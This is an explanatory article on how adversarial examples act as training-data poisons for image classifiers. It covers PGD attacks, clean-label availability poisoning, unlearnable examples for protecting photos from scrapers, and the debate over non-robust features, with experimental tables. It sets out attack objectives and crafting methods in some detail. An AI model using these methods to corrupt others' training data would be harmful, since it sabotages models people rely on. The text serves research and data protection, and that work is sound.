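# Why adversarial examples work as training poisons: targeted and untargeted attacks and non-robust features

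## What does it mean to poison training data with adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, changed by a small, optimised perturbation so that a trained model misclassifies it. A person looking at an altered picture of a dog still sees a dog, but the network classifies it as a cat. Data poisoning means altering a model's training data so that the trained model makes mistakes. Researchers mostly studied the two separately until Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) combined them in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They trained new networks on adversarial examples that kept their original, correct labels. The new networks fitted this data almost perfectly, but most of them did worse than random guessing on ordinary photographs.

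A person looking through such a dataset would find nothing wrong, because every picture matches its label. The damage must come from the perturbations, and understanding how requires knowing how an attacker computes them.

### Classifiers, losses and small perturbations

An image classifier is a function $F$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, often millions of them, that takes an image $x$ and returns a probability for each class. A loss $L$ measures how badly that output fits the true label $y$. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. For a picture of a dog, the loss is about 0.01 if the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 99 per cent, and about 4.6 if it gives 1 per cent. Training lowers the average loss over the training set by gradient descent, which calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise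 or lower the loss, then moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. The result is usually measured by clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed, correctly labelled test images that the trained classifier gets right.

An attacker can use the same method to change the image while keeping the parameters fixed. The gradient then shows how each pixel value would have to change for the loss to rise. To keep the change hard to see, the attacker limits its size to a perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the most common choice in this literature, the budget caps the change to each colour value. Digital images usually store a pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so a budget of 8/255 lets a red value of 120 move anywhere between 112 and 128, or about 3 per cent of the range in either direction. But the attacker can change every number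 at once, and even a 32 × 32 image from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 50,000 training images in ten classes, contains 3,072 of them. Thousands of changes that are individually invisible can together cause a large change in the network's output.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to find those nudges. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its update as, in essence,

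$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

The attack starts from a random point within the budget of the original image. Each step moves every pixel value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back within that limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that the attack does not depend on a favorable starting point, though they acknowledged that it cannot rule out an isolated perturbation with much higher loss that gradient methods fail to find.

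This form of PGD is an untargeted attack because it raises the loss on the true class without specifying which wrong class should result. To push the image towards a chosen class, the attacker replaces $y$ with that class and lowers the loss instead of raising it.

### Poisoning, and the trouble with the word "targeted"

An evasion attack changes a network's input at test time without changing the network itself. A poisoner instead changes the training data, and usually does not intervene at test time.

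Poisoning attacks can have different goals, which Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) illustrate with a street sign classifier in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers. In availability poisoning, which they call indiscriminate, the attacker wants to lower accuracy across the board, so that the classifier mistakes stop signs in general for speed limit signs. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the classifier to misread one particular stop sign and otherwise work normally. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some of the training images, and the trained model then misreads any stop sign that bears the patch. Unlike the other two, a backdoor attack also requires access to the input at test time, because the attacker must place the trigger there, as *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) points out. Good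 overall accuracy helps hide targeted and backdoor attacks, whereas low accuracy is the goal of availability poisoning, the kind of attack that Fowl and colleagues reported.

"Targeted" usually means one thing in work on poisoning and another in work on adversarial examples. Cinà and colleagues distinguish between which samples the model should get wrong and which wrong answer it should give. Writers on poisoning usually use "targeted" to describe the choice of samples. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, define targeted poisoning by its effect on "a small number of targeted samples", and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) treats "untargeted attack" as a synonym for availability attack. Writers on adversarial examples use "targeted" to mean that the perturbation aims at a chosen class. An availability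 attack that pushes every dog towards "cat" is therefore untargeted in the poisoning sense but targeted in the adversarial-example sense. Fowl and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling it *class-targeted*.

### The poisoner, the victim and the scraper

The threat model is a set of assumptions about what the poisoner and the victim can do. The poisoner may change the pixels of the training images within the budget, normally 8/255, but leaves the labels correct. Security researchers call this clean-label poisoning. The poisoner does not know the victim's architecture, random initialisation or training routine. The victim trains a new network, called the victim model, from scratch on the poisoned images. The lower the victim model's clean accuracy, the more successful the poisoner is.

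The poisoner cannot inspect the victim model, so they compute the perturbations against a crafting model, a network they train on clean data and then freeze. The method relies on transfer, which means that a perturbation that fools one network often fools another trained independently. Fowl and colleagues crafted their main poisons on a ResNet-18, a common and fairly small image network, and the poisons harmed victim models of all five architectures they tried.

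In the main experiments the poisoner alters every image in the training set. Cinà and colleagues considered that a "very demanding setting" for earlier attacks of the same type, because trainers collect data from many places and an outsider will seldom control most of it. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) raises the same objection to one of the stealthier attacks. As a criticism of sabotage this seems right. But the poisoner whom Fowl and colleagues had in mind is the publisher of the data: a social media company that perturbs its users' photographs before it displays them, so that anyone who scrapes the site gets pictures that people can enjoy and networks cannot use. Such a company controls all of its own images as a matter of course. (The motive is not purely altruistic, since the company also keeps its commercial advantage in user data.)

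Because of that use, the data produced by availability poisoning is also called unlearnable examples, and the reasons for wanting them have grown. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, cite lawsuits over scraped pictures, such as *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, and the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content and honour machine-readable copyright reservations. Lawsuits and regulators respond after the misuse has happened, whereas a perturbation is already in the picture when someone copies it. In this setting, the "attacker" is the party whose data is at risk of misuse.

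The change of motive also changes what counts as success. Vassilev and colleagues note that availability poisoning is usually easy to detect because the model's accuracy collapses. That is a problem for a saboteur but not necessarily for a photographer, since a scraper who discovers that the pictures are useless still has no working model. If the scraper also has clean pictures from elsewhere, however, the model does not collapse. When Fowl and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images, the model performed about as well as one trained on the clean images alone. Adding the poisoned images raised accuracy by about three percentage points when only a tenth of the images were clean, and not at all when half were. In such cases, the photographer can expect at most that the protected pictures will add little to the model's accuracy.

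### An objective that nobody can solve directly

Formally, the poisoner wants perturbations $\delta_i$, one for each training image $x_i$, that make the victim's test loss as high as possible. Fowl and colleagues write this as a problem on two levels:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L\big(F(x;\theta(\delta)),\,y\big)\right]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

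The lower line describes the victim's training, which finds parameters $\theta(\delta)$ that minimise the training loss on the perturbed images. The upper line describes the poisoner's aim, which is for those parameters to have a high average loss on clean images from the ordinary distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the perturbations that the budget allows.

For simple models such as support vector machines, the lower problem has an exact solution, which early work on poisoning used. With a deep network, the poisoner must work out how changing a pixel would alter the parameters at the end of training. Each step of improvement to the perturbations requires recording an entire training run and computing gradients backwards through it. A run of 100 passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images makes roughly 39,000 updates. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes.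 One group trained a separate network to generate the perturbations, which Fowl and colleagues report took five to seven days on a graphics processor even for simple datasets.

Their own substitute drops the lower level altogether. The poisoner takes the crafting model with its fixed parameters $\theta^*$ and attacks it with PGD. The untargeted version raises the crafting model's loss on the true class:

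$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \sum_i L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i\big).$$

The class-targeted version lowers its loss on another class, $g(y_i)$:

$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \sum_i L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i)\big).$$

The label mapping $g$ is a permutation of the classes that sends no class to itself. If $g$ sends "hen" to "ostrich", then every hen in the dataset gets a perturbation towards "ostrich", and no other class does. An attack matrix records the outcome of either kind of attack. Each row represents a true class and gives the share of its images that the crafting model assigns to each class after the attack. If a class-targeted attack succeeds, nearly all of each row is in the cell for its target class. After an untargeted attack, the crafting model assigns the images to whichever classes the gradient led them towards.

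Because $\theta^*$ is fixed, either sum splits into a separate small problem for each image, so a company can perturb photographs one by one as its users upload them. Fowl and colleagues spent 250 PGD steps on each image. However, neither sum includes the victim, the network that is later trained on these images. A high loss for one frozen network does not logically imply that a different network will generalise badly after training on the same images. Experiments show that it does, and this result needs an explanation.

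### Why adversarial training does not do the same harm

The finding looks stranger still beside adversarial training, the standard method for making networks resistant to attack, which also consists of training on adversarial examples with correct labels. Mądry and colleagues state its objective for the whole data distribution. For a finite training set, and in the notation of the poisoner's problem, it becomes

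$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The poisoner's problem contains the same two operations in the opposite order. In adversarial training, the perturbations adapt to the network. Each time training comes to an image, it runs PGD again from a new random start against the current network. Suppose the network has begun to treat a faint, cat-like texture as a sign of "dog". The next perturbation will exploit this, so relying on the texture raises the loss, and the network has to use patterns that still predict the label under any perturbation within the budget. In poisoning, the network adapts to fixed perturbations, because the victim trains on the same perturbation of the same image on every pass. If a faint texture goes with the label "dog" in the poisoned data, it does so every time, and the network can lower its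 loss by relying on it.

A result from Mądry and colleagues fits this explanation. When they replaced PGD with a cruder attack that takes a single large step, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations it produced and did poorly on natural images, at least when the perturbation budget was large. Renewing the perturbations does not seem to be enough if they remain predictable.

### What a fixed perturbation might carry

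The leading account of what the victim learns starts from a distinction between two kinds of pattern in images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) drew this distinction and defined it formally.

A robust feature is a pattern that still predicts the class after any perturbation within the budget. The outline of a dog's head is a likely example, since changing pixel values by up to 8 out of 255 cannot erase it.

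A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the class of ordinary images but that a perturbation within the budget can reverse. An example might be a weak texture, spread over thousands of pixels, that is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs and that people never notice.

On this view, an attack that makes a classifier see a dog as a cat adds non-robust cat features to the picture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) summarises the claim the same way, though it disputes how useful such features are. The picture is still labelled "dog", so a victim model that trains on it learns to associate cat features with dogs, and then misclassifies ordinary cats at test time. On a rival account, the perturbations need not contain cat features at all. They might only supply a shortcut, an easily learned signal that predicts the training labels but is absent or misleading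 at test time.

Relabelling can test the first account. The experimenter labels the perturbed dogs "cat", the class that the perturbation aimed at or produced, and trains a new network on them. If the perturbations carry real features of cats, the network should be able to recognise ordinary cats, even though no training picture labelled "cat" looked like a cat to a person.

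## What is the evidence that adversarial perturbations carry learnable features?

The idea that perturbations carry learnable features goes back to Ilyas and colleagues, who ran this relabelling test in 2019, two years before Fowl and colleagues published their poisons. Ilyas and colleagues wanted to explain why adversarial examples exist, and they proposed non-robust features as the cause. Earlier work mostly treated adversarial examples as aberrations that arise either because images have so many dimensions that a decision boundary is always close by, or because the network has overfitted to chance patterns in its training set.

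*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics by the same six researchers, describes what the test would show if the older view were right. Suppose a network is sensitive to a pattern that has nothing to do with cats outside its own training set. An attacker can add the pattern to a picture of a dog to make the network classify it as a cat. A new network trained on such pictures with the label "cat" will learn a pattern that doesn't help it classify ordinary photographs, so it should do no better than guessing on them.

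### What counts as a feature

The formal definitions are for two classes, where the label $y$ is either $+1$ (say, cat) or $-1$ (dog). A feature is any function $f$ that takes an image and returns a number. It might measure how furry the picture looks, or something people have no name for. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature to have a mean of zero and a variance of one over the data. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful.

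A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho.$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ and labels $y$ from the ordinary distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature and label have the same sign and negative when their signs differ, so the average measures how well the two agree. The minimum agreement required is $\rho$, and the scaling keeps agreement from exceeding 1.

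A useful feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma.$$

The constraint $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$ keeps the perturbation within the budget, and $\inf$ is the lowest value the product can reach under that constraint. The attacker chooses the worst perturbation for each image separately, and the feature's average agreement with the label must still be at least $\gamma$.

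A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but does not meet the second for any $\gamma \geq 0$. This means that it points to the right class on ordinary images, but an attack can make it point, on average, to the wrong one.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both very predictive and very easy to reverse. Suppose that each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image is, on average, one step out of 255 brighter than usual in pictures of cats and one step darker in pictures of dogs, and also varies independently by about 20 steps. We can learn almost nothing from a single value. But when we add up all the deviations, the class shifts the total by 3,072 steps and the random variation shifts it by only about 1,100, so the sign of the total identifies the animal more than 99 per cent of the time. After scaling, the agreement $\mathbb{E}[y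 \cdot f(x)]$ is about 0.94. An attacker who moves every value two steps against the pattern turns $+3{,}072$ into $-3{,}072$ and the agreement into $-0.94$. Real colour values do not vary independently, so real non-robust features are surely messier than this, but faint signals can add up in the same way.

The framework treats a classifier as a weighted sum of features, and the sign of the sum gives the predicted class. Ordinary training gives weight to any feature that correlates with the label, and the loss does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones. Adversarial training penalises weight on features that an attacker can reverse.

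### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues first trained a standard ResNet-50 on clean images. They then chose a target class $t$ for each training image in one of two ways. In the random-target dataset, they drew $t$ uniformly from all classes, including the true one. In the fixed-target dataset, $t$ was always $y+1$, the class after the true class $y$, with the last class wrapping round to the first. On CIFAR-10 this maps every cat to "deer" and every dog to "frog", which is the kind of label mapping that a class-targeted attack uses.

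Next they ran 100 steps of PGD to lower the standard network's loss on $t$. They limited the perturbation to 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, this changes each value by a little over 2 out of 255. The usual poisoning budget of 8/255 per value allows an $\ell_2$ change more than three times as large. They labelled the perturbed image $t$ and discarded the original label. To a person, every label in the fixed-target dataset looks wrong, with dogs marked "frog", frogs marked "horse" and so on.

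Finally, they trained a new network on the relabelled images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified test images with their true labels. They repeated the experiment with a perturbation budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs that they sorted into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training data | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
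|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. Both networks scored far higher, although no person could have learned the classes from the same pictures and labels. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the perturbations exploit quirks of a single network.

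The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge than those for CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size. Dog breeds make up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes behind the nine groups, so a classifier that always predicted "dog" would score about 58 per cent if the test images are spread evenly over those classes. But neither relabelled dataset favours that prediction, because random targets make all nine labels equally common, and the fixed mapping gives dog images the next group's label, making that label the most common.

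Two details make the CIFAR-10 numbers more trustworthy. Ilyas and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training rather than the best accuracy reached during it, because images held out from a relabelled dataset have the same wrong labels and can't be used to decide when to stop. They also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected independently by other researchers. The fixed-target network scored 44 per cent on it and the random-target network 55 per cent, so the result does not come from years of tuning to the original test set.

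### Why the fixed targets are the harder test

The fixed-target network has the lower score, but its result is more surprising. With random targets, the visible content of an image is unrelated to its label, so a network has little except the perturbations to learn from, unless it memorises each image. When the targets are fixed, the visible content predicts the label perfectly. A network could fit the whole training set by learning, for example, that anything shaped like a dog is a "frog", and it would then get nearly every ordinary image wrong.

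With two classes, the definitions make this exact. The fixed mapping swaps the labels, so $t = -y$. If a feature is γ-robustly useful, then $y \cdot f(x+\delta)$ averages at least $\gamma$ whatever perturbations the attacker chooses, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,t \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \le -\gamma.$$

No perturbation within the budget can make a robust feature agree with the new label on average. The network therefore cannot have used robust features to learn anything from this dataset that works on ordinary images.

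Random targets do not give the same guarantee. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that the attacker can change by only 0.1. Under random labels, its correlation with the target starts at zero, because half the cats are labelled "dog" and half the dogs are labelled "cat". The attack then moves the feature by up to 0.1 towards the target in every image, which raises the correlation to about 0.1. A network could learn to recognise real cats from that small correlation without using any non-robust feature. Goh (2019) confirmed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that some of this happens. A linear classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5 per cent accuracy after training on the random-target data, but only 6.81 per cent after training on the fixed-target data. Engstrom and colleagues say that they built the fixed-target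 dataset largely to prevent this.

They also compared the influence of the two kinds of feature by scoring the fixed-target network against the shifted labels, counting "frog" as the right answer for a dog. The network predicted the true class for 43.7 per cent of test images, the shifted class for 16.2 per cent, and one of the other eight classes for about 40 per cent. So the visible features misled the network on some images, which probably explains much of the fall in accuracy from 63.3 to 43.7 per cent. But the network's predictions agreed with the non-robust features more than twice as often as with the visible ones.

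A mathematical model from Ilyas and colleagues helps explain why a network would rely on a signal that nobody can see rather than one in plain view. In the model, each class is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points, centred at $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. If the measurements vary independently, the best classifier weights each one by $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$, its average divided by its variance. For example, a large, noisy measurement with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 gets a weight of 2, while a tiny, precise one with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02 gets a weight of 250. For a typical member of the positive class, the first contributes 4 to the total and the second contributes 25. An attacker who lowers the second measurement by 0.2 changes its contribution to −25 and flips the predicted class, although the first measurement still clearly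 indicates the correct class.

The classifier is right to rely on the precise measurement, because ignoring it would reduce accuracy on ordinary data. Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training in this model leaves the averages unchanged but makes the learned variances more alike as the perturbation budget grows, so the classifier gives less weight to the small, precise measurements. The model shows that adversarial vulnerability doesn't require anything pathological, though it doesn't establish whether deep networks trained on photographs behave the same way.

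The fixed-target result also rules out an explanation that the formal definition of a non-robust feature allows. The sum of a robust, useful feature and a useless one that is easy to perturb might count as useful and non-robust. An attack would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the perturbed images would attach the useful part to the wrong class and fail on ordinary images. The network did not fail, so the perturbations must have carried something more than such mixtures. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their experiments support a finer distinction than their definitions express.

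Images perturbed in this way become a class-targeted poison if they keep their original labels, which then match the visible features but not the invisible ones.

### The control with a robust crafting model

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether a network can recover the classes from any perturbed and relabelled dataset, regardless of what the perturbations contain. They rebuilt both datasets with the same budget, but computed the perturbations against an adversarially trained network instead of a standard one. Such a network has learned to ignore non-robust features, so inserting them does not help PGD change its prediction, and a perturbation within the budget seldom changes that prediction.

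Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 63.3 to 25.2 per cent for random targets and from 43.7 to 5.8 per cent for fixed targets. The network trained on fixed targets scored 65.5 per cent on the shifted labels. It had learned, as a person would from those pictures, that dogs are called "frogs". The 25.2 per cent is still well above chance, most likely because of the loophole in the cat-and-dog example, since perturbations against a robust network can only change robust features.

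Both datasets contain small, optimised perturbations and the same wrong labels, but a new network learns the true classes from the fixed-target data only when the crafting model relied on non-robust features.

### Removing features from the training images

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, removing non-robust features from the data. If these features make networks vulnerable, an ordinarily trained network should be more resistant without them. Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete some of them, so the researchers used a trained network as a filter.

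The filter was an adversarially trained network. Its last layer but one turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, $h(x)$, and the final layer chooses the class from a weighted sum of them. For each training image $x$, the researchers picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until its list matched that of $x$ as closely as possible:

$$\min_{x_r} \; \left\| h(x_r) - h(x) \right\|_2.$$

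Ilyas and colleagues gave the result, $x_r$, the label of $x$. The starting image was chosen at random, so whatever remained of it had no systematic relation to that label. Only the features that the robust network used should still have predicted the class. They call this the robust dataset and its images "robustified". To make a non-robust counterpart, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one.

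They then trained new networks on each version without adversarial training and attacked those networks. The last two columns give the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each network still classified correctly under attack, for two $\ell_2$ budgets.

| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
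| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robustified images, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust images, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified images raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.5 to 48.2 per cent. Defences against adversarial examples often look better than they are because they are tested with weak attacks. The researchers therefore tried up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a different loss function, and accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points.

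The network is only partly robust, and some of the shortfall comes from the method. At the smaller perturbation budget, the network resisted attack on 77.3 per cent of its training images, 62.5 per cent of new images passed through the same filter, and 48.3 per cent of ordinary test images. The first drop comes from overfitting, and the second from the difference between filtered and real images.

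Most of the non-robust images still look like the random pictures they started from, so their labels seem wrong to a person. Yet a network trained on them reached 87.7 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images, though it had almost no resistance to attack. This result depends heavily on the starting image. When the procedure started from random noise instead of a photograph, the non-robust version gave only 45.6 per cent, while the robustified version still gave 84.1 per cent. Ilyas and colleagues suspect that the non-robust images made from noise are too unlike real photographs.

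Both cases used standard training, and whether the network could resist attack depended only on the images. Adversarial vulnerability therefore cannot be purely a defect of the architecture or of gradient descent. The result also means that a poisoner who controls only the images can still influence which features the victim model relies on.

### Why the features transfer

A poisoner needs perturbations that work on networks they have never seen. If non-robust features belong to the data, that would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar photographs would learn many of the same predictive patterns, and an attack that reverses those patterns in one would reverse them in the other.

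Ilyas and colleagues predicted from this that some architectures should be better than others at learning the particular non-robust features that a ResNet-50 uses. Those architectures should learn more from the fixed-target dataset and, after ordinary training on clean data, should also misclassify more adversarial examples crafted on a ResNet-50. They tested VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50 itself. Clean accuracy after training on the fixed-target data ranged from roughly 25 to 50 per cent, and the architectures with higher accuracy were also more vulnerable to the transferred attacks. The relation held when they counted an attack as successful only if it produced the intended class rather than any wrong class.

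The experiment used only five architectures, one of which was the crafting model's own. Closely related designs might both learn more from each other's perturbations and share weaknesses for some reason that has little to do with the data. But the experiment does rule out one explanation of the relabelling results, that the perturbations merely encode the crafting model's parameters and the new network copies them. A VGG-16 has no layers into which it could copy a ResNet-50's weights. If the new network inherits anything, it must be the features. Engstrom and colleagues respond to the suggestion that this is "distillation" (training one network to imitate another) by saying that it is exactly their hypothesis.

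Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that hardly transfer, and networks could not learn to classify ordinary images from them. Engstrom and colleagues added his dataset to their plot of the five architectures and report that it fell on the same line. Nakkiran's examples also show that a perturbation can fool a network without carrying any learnable feature. This is consistent with the claim by Ilyas and colleagues, who said only that adversarial examples *can* arise from useful features and that those made by the standard attacks do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that don't arise from useful features "adversarial bugs", while *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) looks for the cause in the way networks pack more features into a layer than it has neurons.

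## How well has the non-robust feature account survived its critics?

Ilyas and colleagues released their paper on 6 May 2019. On 6 August, the online journal Distill published *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), which contains six comments on the paper and replies from the original researchers. Three comments bear directly on the relabelling experiment. Nakkiran made adversarial examples from which networks learn nothing useful, Goh looked for robust features in the relabelled data, and Eric Wallace argued that the new network merely copies the model used to craft the adversarial examples.

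In their replies, Engstrom and colleagues said readers had misread the paper as claiming that adversarial examples cannot be bugs and that they result purely from the dataset. Their claim was only that removing bugs from networks would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples.

### Adversarial examples without features

Nakkiran suspected that PGD adds features of the target class almost by accident. If an attacker pushes a picture of a dog towards "plane", the gradient may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. He wanted perturbations that fool one network without any such help. He trained a ResNet-18, $f$, to attack, and ten more networks $f_i$ of the same design from different random starting points. To push an image $x$ of class $y$ towards a target class $t$, he lowered

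$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right].$$

The left-hand term rewards a perturbation for fooling $f$, and the average on the right rewards it for leaving the other ten networks confident of the true class. A pattern that all the networks recognise as "plane" therefore improves the first term but worsens the second, so the attack has to rely on peculiarities of $f$.

He then repeated the fixed-target experiment. The last two columns show the newly trained network's scores on ordinary test images, measured against their true labels and against the shifted labels.

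| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools $f$ | Fools a new network | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled $f$ almost every time, but a network that trained on them learned the shifted labels and almost nothing about the true ones. So bugs exist and are easy to make. The experiment also works as a control for the original one. Both kinds of perturbation stay within the same budget and fool the crafting model equally well, but networks learn the true classes only from the kind that other networks also respond to.

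The same table weakens one argument from Engstrom and colleagues. Their fixed-target network followed the perturbations more often than the visible content, and they argued that the visible content should have dominated if PGD merely leaked a few features. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ replication, the visible content did dominate, by 40.4 to 23.7 per cent. He used a different norm from Ilyas and colleagues, and only 10 PGD steps where they used 100, and either difference might explain the change. His 23.7 per cent is still well above the 10 per cent expected from guessing and the 2.5 per cent of his control. The perturbations carry a real signal in both experiments, but its strength relative to the visible content depends on how the attacker computes them.

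Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argued, has no non-robust features. Its images are entirely black or white, with a little random noise in each pixel, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, and changes of 0.01 per pixel then made it misclassify almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to bend its decision boundary sharply around individual images. When Nakkiran stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was robust. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that this demonstrated that overfitting can cause adversarial vulnerability by itself.

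His complaint about the definition of a non-robust feature is harder to answer. For any robust feature, one can define a new function that equals it on every image that could occur naturally but differs on slightly perturbed images, which never do. The new function is just as useful but not robust, so by the formal definition every dataset has non-robust features. The definition is informative only if it restricts which functions count, for example to those that networks learn. The relabelling results still stand because they concern what real networks learned, but the support for the account comes from those experiments rather than from the formal definition.

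### How common are the bugs?

Nakkiran's examples would threaten the explanation of poisoning if PGD usually produced bugs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, January 2026) measured how often it does. The method relies on an earlier observation that networks of the same design learn very similar decision boundaries even when they start from different random parameters. A perturbation that changes features of the data should therefore affect all of these networks, while a bug should affect only the network under attack.

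For each network they attacked, they trained four more copies from new random starting points and averaged the copies' outputs, written $\tilde f$. They then compared $\tilde f$ before and after the perturbation:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}}) \,\|\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho}.$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The denominator $\rho$ is the average distance between clean images from the same two classes. A score of 1 means that the four copies' outputs differ as much between the original dog and the perturbed dog as they would between the original dog and a real cat. A score near 0 means that the perturbation hardly changed the copies' outputs.

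Two checks support the measure. In the first, Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiments with low-scoring perturbations made by Nakkiran's method. New networks trained with ordinary PGD perturbations reached 62.0 per cent accuracy on random targets and 33.4 per cent on fixed ones, compared with 11.3 and 7.8 per cent for the low-scoring perturbations. The other check applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that the attacked network had seen in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target class 95.1 per cent of the time, whereas 85.7 per cent of the bugs went back to their true class. Most trainers apply such changes to their images, which would also make a poison made of bugs less effective.

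Crawford and colleagues then attacked CIFAR-10 test images with 100 steps of class-targeted PGD at several budgets. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10, for ResNet-50 networks trained in three ways. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for parameters at which the loss stays low even if the parameters change slightly.

| Budget (ℓ∞) | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
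|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

At a budget of 1/255, bugs make up nearly two-thirds of successful attacks, although most attacks at that budget fail. At 8/255, the usual budget for poisoning, bugs almost vanish. Crawford and colleagues infer that a bug generally needs a smaller change than a feature does, and that PGD tends to alter features once the budget is large enough. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, bugs persisted at larger budgets. Among successful attacks on a ResNet-18, 10.3 per cent still scored below 0.10 at 8/255, and 1.2 per cent did at 16/255.

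The SAM column suggests that bugs come from a distorted decision boundary, as Nakkiran proposed. SAM removed many bugs at small perturbation budgets but did not make the features harder to change. The average ℓ2 perturbation needed to alter them was 0.38 with or without SAM, against 1.61 after adversarial training. The loss around bugs also had unusually sharp dips, which fits Nakkiran's explanation.

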